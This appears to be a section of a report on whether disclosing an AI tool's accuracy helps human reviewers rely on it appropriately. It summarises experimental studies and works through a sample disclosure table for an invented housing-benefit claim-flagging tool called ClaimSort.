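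### Whether a stated accuracy changes reliance

Several experiments have told people how accurate a tool is, and most show that this affects how much people follow it. There is less evidence that it helps them tell the tool's good advice from its bad advice.

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online participants to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the predictions of a model that was right 87% of the time, they reached 61.9%. When they also learned the model's accuracy, they reached 74.6%.

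This is a large gain from one sentence, but it doesn't require any skill at spotting errors. If participants follow a share f of the predictions at random and reverse the rest, their accuracy is 0.87f + 0.13(1 − f), which is 61.9% when they follow 66% of the predictions and 74.6% when they follow 83%. The whole improvement could therefore have come from people following the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. They would have been even more accurate if they had followed it every time.

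Relying more on a tool reduces errors only if the tool is accurate enough. In the earlier example with invented numbers, reviewers made the wrong decision in 50% of cases when the tool was wrong and in 3% when it was right. If an impressive accuracy figure made them follow the tool more, these rates might become 60% and 1.5%. The joint error would then fall if the tool were wrong in less than about 13% of cases and rise if it were wrong more often. It would fall from 7.7% to about 7.4% with a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, but rise from about 14.8% to 16.1% with one that is wrong 25% of the time. An inflated accuracy claim can therefore cause errors that would not occur if reviewers were given no accuracy figure.

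People respond to a claimed accuracy figure whether or not it is true. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) told participants that a model predicting the results of speed dates was right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time. Everyone saw the same predictions. Those who were told a higher figure changed their answers to match the model more often, though the effect shrank once they had seen how the model performed. In courts and welfare offices, where people rarely learn the right answer, the claimed figure may influence them for longer.

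Explaining a system's accuracy figure more clearly may not be enough to make people rely on the system appropriately. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy Affect Human Reliance on the System* (2023), He, Buijsman and Gadiraju gave 281 people a loan-prediction task and used everyday analogies to try to clarify the system's accuracy. Participants tended to rely on the system too little, and the analogies did not make their reliance more appropriate.

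A figure for each case seems more promising, because it can differ between good and bad advice. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Participants predicted people's incomes with the help of a model that sometimes showed its confidence in each prediction. They trusted the model more when its confidence was high than when it was low, as they should. But their final answers were no more accurate, apparently because they had little knowledge to add and were unsure about the same cases where the model's confidence was low.

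The best results come from describing where a tool fails. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), 225 participants classified reviews, satellite images and birds, and some of them learned how well the AI did on particular types of case. These descriptions could raise the accuracy of people's final answers by helping them notice the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was better than they were.

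The participants in these experiments were mostly paid online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. Professionals such as radiologists or judges might use the figures better, or they might ignore them, as most clinicians apparently ignored the information about predictive tools in health records. There is enough evidence to doubt that an accuracy figure on a label will by itself make human review effective. The figure is still worth publishing because buyers need it, even if reviewers don't use it.

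### A model disclosure

The table shows a possible disclosure for an invented tool, ClaimSort, which helps a city check housing benefit claims. Each range in brackets is a 95% interval, roughly the values that are plausible given the test results.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | ClaimSort 3.2, with the flag set at a score of 60 |
| Task | Flags claims that may be overpaid, so that a caseworker can check them. Not for refusing or stopping benefits |
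| Population | 4,000 claims chosen at random from those the city decided between January and June 2026, of which 200 (5%) were overpaid |
| Reference standard | Full review by two senior officers who did not see the flags |
| Sensitivity | 150 of 200 overpaid claims flagged: 75% (69–81%) |
| Specificity | 3,496 of 3,800 correct claims left unflagged: 92% (91–93%) |
| Positive predictive value | 150 of 454 flags right: 33% (29–37%) |
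| Tool-alone error | 354 of 4,000 claims: 8.9% |
| Unaided error | 196 of 4,000 decisions wrong: 4.9% (80 overpayments missed, 116 correct claims questioned) |
| Joint error | 148 of 4,000 decisions wrong: 3.7% (52 overpayments missed, 96 correct claims questioned) |
| Difference | 1.2 points fewer errors with the tool (0.3–2.1) |
| Known weakness | Flags only 20 of 40 overpaid claims from self-employed people: 50% (35–65%) |
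| Date and tester | September 2026, by the city's audit office |
| Expiry | At the next version, a change of threshold, or September 2027 |

ClaimSort alone makes nearly twice as many errors as the caseworkers alone, but the caseworkers make fewer errors when they use it. A reader who saw only ClaimSort's own error rate might reject a useful tool. The error rate of caseworkers using ClaimSort would not show that two-thirds of the tool's flags are false, or that it misses half of the overpaid claims from self-employed people.

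The disclosure also shows how well review works. Wrong advice led to 97 of the 148 wrong decisions, so caseworkers failed to correct 27% of the tool's 354 errors. They failed to correct most of its missed overpayments (36 of 50), but only a fifth of its false flags (61 of 304). The city could improve the process by having caseworkers check a random sample of unflagged claims.

Many organisations could not afford to have two officers review 4,000 claims and then two caseworkers decide each one. A small council could test a few hundred claims, report wider ranges and write "not measured" beside the joint error. It should keep that line so that readers know nobody tested the caseworkers.

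Caseworkers don't need the whole table on their screens. Beside each flag, the software could show that one flag in three is right and that it often misses overpaid claims from self-employed people. A claimant could get a short paragraph with the decision:

"Software flagged your claim for checking. In our last test, about one in three flagged claims was overpaid. A caseworker then read your file and made the decision. You can ask another officer, who will not see the flag, to review the decision."

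A review by a second officer who won't see the flag gives the claimant an independent check and gives the city a continuing test of its first decisions. The people who ask for a review are not typical, so the results would not replace a random sample. But if second officers began reversing far more decisions after an update, the city would have good reason to test the new version sooner.
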